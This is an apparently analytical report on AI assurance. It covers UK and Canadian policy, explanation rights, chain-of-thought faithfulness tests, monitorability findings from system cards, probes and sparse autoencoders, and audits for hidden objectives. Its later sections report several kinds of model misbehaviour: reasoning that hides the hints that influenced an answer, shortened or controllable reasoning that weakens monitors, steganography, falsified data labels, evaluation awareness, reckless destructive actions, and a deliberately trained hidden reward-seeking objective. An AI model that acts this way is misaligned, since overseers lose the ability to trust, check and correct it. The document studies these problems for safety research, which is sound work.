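The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government has instead tried to improve the market for checking AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms are a fairly small part of this market, and the rest includes companies that check their own systems.

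Anyone can sell AI assurance, so customers also need a way to judge the assurers. The roadmap proposed a group of experts and industry bodies to work towards a voluntary code of ethics and, eventually, professional certification. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund, and work on the skills assurers need and the information they should be able to see. Access to information matters especially for explanations, because an assurer who can only query a model may have to rely on methods like LIME and SHAP, which a dishonest developer can fool. An assurer who has the model's weights and training data can test it in other ways.

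Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched the group in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing. The roadmap's website now has a note saying that it dates from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the roadmap's future depends partly on whether later ministers support it. The roadmap does not require companies to explain decisions or reach any level of accuracy.

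Canada is taking a firmer approach in finance. Its regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, the risk of losses or other harm from a faulty or misused model. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) describes the guideline as setting a deadline for banks and insurers to prove how their AI makes decisions.

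The guideline expects banks and insurers to show how their models work, keep a list of them, rate the risk of each, have someone independent review them and monitor them in use. A regulator can ask for much more technical detail than a customer could follow, and can compare the explanation with the review and the monitoring results. But the guideline covers risk management within institutions and does not give refused applicants a new right to an explanation.

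### Who receives an explanation, and who receives evidence of accuracy

| Instrument | What must be explained, and to whom | Separate evidence of accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Limits and interpretation of outputs, to deployers and overseers | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with declared figures | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | AI's role and the main elements of a decision, to the person affected | None under this right | Usable from December 2027 |
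| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Procedure and principles actually applied, to the person affected | None under this right, but people can check their own data | In force |
| EASA's approach | How results arise, to engineers, investigators and users | Learning assurance | Specifications proposed in November 2025 |
| NIST framework | How the system works and what its outputs mean, to suit the audience | Validity and reliability, as the base | Voluntary |
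| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Whatever the stakeholder needs to know | None, as other standards cover it | Voluntary |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | How models work, to reviewers and the regulator | Independent review and monitoring | From May 2027 |

Neither of the two rights that belong to the person affected comes with evidence of accuracy.

### A lawful explanation of a wrong decision

A right to an explanation is most useful when a decision rests on incorrect facts, and much less useful when the facts are right but the model's prediction is wrong. For example, if a lender's records list a debt that the applicant has already paid, an explanation that mentions the debt lets her correct the record.

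Suppose a lender's model refuses 200 loan applicants, 150 of whom would have repaid. Each of the 200 receives a short, faithful explanation, such as "We would have approved your application if your income had been €3,000 higher." All 200 explanations could meet the Court of Justice's standard, although 150 of the refusals were based on a wrong prediction.

The lender's accuracy figures may not reveal this either. The lender knows that 97% of the people it approved repaid their loans, but not what the refused applicants would have done, so 97% is not the model's accuracy. Counting everyone, the model was right about 776 + 50 = 826 people, or 82.6%. Predicting that every applicant would repay would have been right for 926. The lender might still prefer its model, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer.

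To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse. If it lent to 20 of the 200, about 15 would probably repay, which would give it good reason to think most of its refusals were mistaken.

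## Explanations of language models as evidence, 2023 to today

A credit model has one task, so a lender can define what counts as a mistake even when mistakes are hard to count. The same large language model, however, may draft a contract, answer a medical question and repair a company's software, so nobody can write a specification that covers every request. Good results on one kind of request are also weak evidence about another.

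The problem gets harder when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that people may give agents goals instead of detailed procedures. Someone who asks an agent to fix a security flaw has not specified which files it may change.

Language models can also explain their own answers. MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules it had used. A language model generates an explanation one word after another, like any other text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Dykstra warns that people may accept a plausible statement that a patch fixes a flaw in place of evidence that it does.

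Some self-explanations can be checked. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then tested whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. As with a lender's counterfactual explanations, this check doesn't show whether the original answer was right.

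### The hint test

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

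In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions:

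1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is B".
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

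rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young's second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, found one in 82.6%.

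| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

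The result for the professor hint depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. The phrase search counted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, while the main judge counted only reasoning that depended on it. A passage that mentions the professor's belief but argues for the answer on other grounds can therefore pass the phrase search and fail the main judge's test.

The models also differed widely. Here are six of the 12, in the order of their scores under the second method:

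| Model | Second method | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Size explained very little of the variation. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 under the main judge and first under the second method.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the main judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. So a faithfulness rate in a safety case means little unless the developer also states the hints and judge used.

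People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final answers may be too short to include much of the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. This is a fair objection to calling the whole chain of thought false, but it doesn't help an auditor much if the missing influence is the one that changed the answer.

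The hint test also catches only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- The model may settle on an answer and then produce reasons for it. Hints can reveal this.
- It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance drops as expected.
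- It may carry information in its exact choice of words, which is called steganography. Researchers can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance then suggests that the original wording mattered.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from the model's chain of thought.

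In these tests, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it. One version of the monitor reads only the chain of thought, one sees only actions and final outputs, and one sees everything. The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

score = (share of true cases the monitor detects) × (share of false cases it correctly clears)

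A monitor that flags everything detects every true case but clears no false ones, so it scores zero. One that detects 80% of true cases and clears 90% of false ones scores 0.72.

At most lengths, Astra's chain of thought gave the monitor less useful information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter passages that omit or weaken the evidence, including some that are empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed with longer passages, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023.

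Astra's final answers to those health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answers had become more faithful even as the reasoning became less so. Other gains are less reassuring. For example, when both models leaked confidential figures in one test, the monitor that saw only actions caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures more clumsily.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can control its reasoning may be able to keep evidence out of it. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra can also do much more than earlier models could without writing out any reasoning, and a monitor then has nothing to read. OpenAI found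 no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

Other developers have reported milder versions of the same trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still legible, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier Mythos model.

### Why people still read imperfect reasoning

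A model's written reasoning can help a monitor even when it is an incomplete account of the computation, because one incriminating sentence can be enough to start an investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 10 of 1,000 programming tasks and the cheating is evident in its reasoning for six of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch those six, which might not have been detectable from the finished programs. The other 994 passages look clean, but four of them come from tasks where the model cheated, so a clean passage lowers the chance of cheating only from 1% to about 0.4%.

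Reasoning text is much better for finding problems than for showing that there are none. This matters for a safety case, which usually has to support the claim that problems are absent.

There is good evidence that language models' explanations contain useful clues about their behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Davies and Bearman also report OpenAI's view that such monitoring would probably have caught the agents in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if it had been running. An explanation can be useful even when it omits some of what influenced the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether reading a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. The gain in accuracy measures how much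 useful information the explanation adds.

Reasoning text can also show that a reassuring test result is weak evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%). But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

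A monitor also has to judge what it reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three language models as a jury to assess analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect.

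For one of the three models, the jury's labels matched the human ones 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across all three models, the jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. According to one analysis, hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program write past the memory set aside for it. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character.

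The model may have reached its wrong answer through the mistaken argument it wrote down, so the jury's failure is not evidence that its reasoning was unfaithful.

### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

If the text is incomplete, researchers can look inside the model instead. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a chosen property in those numbers. To build one, researchers:

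1. collect examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests
2. run the model on them and record the activations at one layer
3. find weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high for one group and low for the other
4. apply the same weights to new requests.

As a toy example, suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the probe has weights of 0.5 and 1 and a threshold of 5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5, so the probe flags the request.

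A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would remove this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, without labelled examples. In a common version, training minimises

|*a* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *a* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ, which cannot be negative, is how strongly that feature is present. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *a*. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

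A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the earlier activations (3, 4) exactly from three units of the first direction plus four of the second, or from five units of the third. Training favours the single feature because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. Researchers then read the texts in which that feature is strongest. If those texts all concern contracts, the researchers might label the feature "contracts", but this label is a human interpretation and can be wrong.

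A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's security analysis included certain reasoning steps. The probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text also did well. They then interfered with one probe's direction while the model was running. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the direction affects the answer, though the margin is modest.

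### The search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools help people find a fault they don't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even when the high score came from a known error. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

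Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.

Safety cases have mostly lacked experiments like this one. But it had only four teams and one faulty model, with no sound model to test for false alarms. The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so the result cannot show how much of their success came from looking inside the model. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, had been a good alternative in this audit, and took this as a sign that ordinary methods are better for understanding training data than the researchers had realised.

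For regulators, the result is a reason to give outside assessors more than the ability to query a model.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different data that included new "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

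Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. Detectors based on a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. Those based on about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

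The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A detector could have used these differences as a shortcut, like the source tag on the horse photographs, so the researchers removed them. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such patterns.

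The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Marks objected that the experiment did not test the main hope for these tools, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce better detectors than a probe trained directly for the job. He also argued that a probe used only to classify requests should not count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from its direction. This distinction is useful for assurance because a probe that flags harmful requests is a test that can be judged by its error rate, while a labelled feature is an explanation whose label somebody has to check.

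Later work makes the labels look less reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The designs could therefore produce good-looking output without finding most of the true features, much as some saliency maps changed little when the network was scrambled.

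A separate dictionary may also be unnecessary. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, one of its main layer types, are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides. They used these neurons to trace which parts of a model cause its outputs. Using neurons directly would avoid the errors of a second network, but people would still have to work out what each neuron does. Proofs like those about small transformers could turn such an explanation into a guarantee, but so far only for very simple tasks.

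### What system cards do with internal evidence

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. The card also cites interpretability analyses indicating that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

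If the analyses are right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden may not do much to fix the problem, because it already represents them as forbidden. The reckless actions were visible in the model's behaviour without this finding, which also does not measure how often they happen. In its launch announcement, Anthropic relied on an automated assessment of behaviour, which found a low level of misconduct similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

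According to the Astra card, OpenAI released the model after its reasoning had become less informative, and gave the model's better behaviour as the reason. In simulated office work without extra instructions, 3.4% of Astra's runs had a harmful or unauthorised outcome, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a replay of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

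The second comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the programming tasks by judging the chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The office results are less prone to this problem because they count outcomes such as unauthorised transactions.

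OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, with a monitor that sees actions as well as reasoning. It also said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not give the limit, so readers cannot check a future release against that commitment. OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating, so such evidence was not yet a replacement for readable reasoning.

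Outsiders have trouble comparing such reports. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and recommended that each report five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning, with relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much the reasoning improves on watching actions alone.

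At least one of the three companies had reported on each item, but none had covered them all. Most of the figures came from the companies' own private tests. The last two items are the closest to ordinary assurance evidence because they measure how well a safeguard works, not just how good the explanations are.

### Testing the people who approve the system

Someone still has to read all this evidence and decide whether to use the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. That is less certain now that teams work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent case that nobody has thought through.

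They propose two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, extends the safety case. It sets out whether the argument is consistent, what evidence it rests on and whether it agrees with knowledge from other fields. It also lists and justifies the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications close enough to the truth to be useful.

The decision-maker writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. For example, they might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI system wrote.

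Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so the method allows decision-makers to rely on experts if they say where they do so and why it is justified. Decision-makers also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager might not know how a test works, which may be harmless if only the result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption the manager doesn't understand, they must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else or postpone the decision.

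A team of four, with two supporting researchers, tried the method over 12 weeks by playing experts and decision-makers. In their main scenario, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The team considered the risk of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people using it.

Barrett and colleagues examined whether RobotCorp could build on a safety case about scheming that Google DeepMind had published. It fitted badly because its main claim covered use inside Google, and they took its threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, so an argument that was sound for Google could still leave RobotCorp exposed to losses a hundred times larger than it could accept.

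The team first narrowed the proposal from general use of the AI model to a coding agent for product developers, then added further controls. They still lacked evidence that the controls would work, and eventually decided to invest in better controls and more evidence instead of deploying the agent. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the case themselves.

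The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. The team chose it because the uncertainty and the stakes are both extreme. Because there is no specific system to measure, the argument relies more on theory and indirect evidence. The team only sketched how the method would apply, but the sketch helped them identify which parts of the argument had less support.

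Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is usable now. The RobotCorp trial supports this in one respect, because the questions led the team to change a weak proposal. But RobotCorp was an invented company, a member of the team had devised the method, and no comparison group used an ordinary safety case.

The team also designed tests of the decision-makers' understanding for all four subjects and all five abilities, but nobody took them. Barrett and colleagues expect prediction to be especially important. For instance, an examiner could tell RobotCorp's chief executive that one of the controls has failed and ask which claims in the safety case no longer hold.
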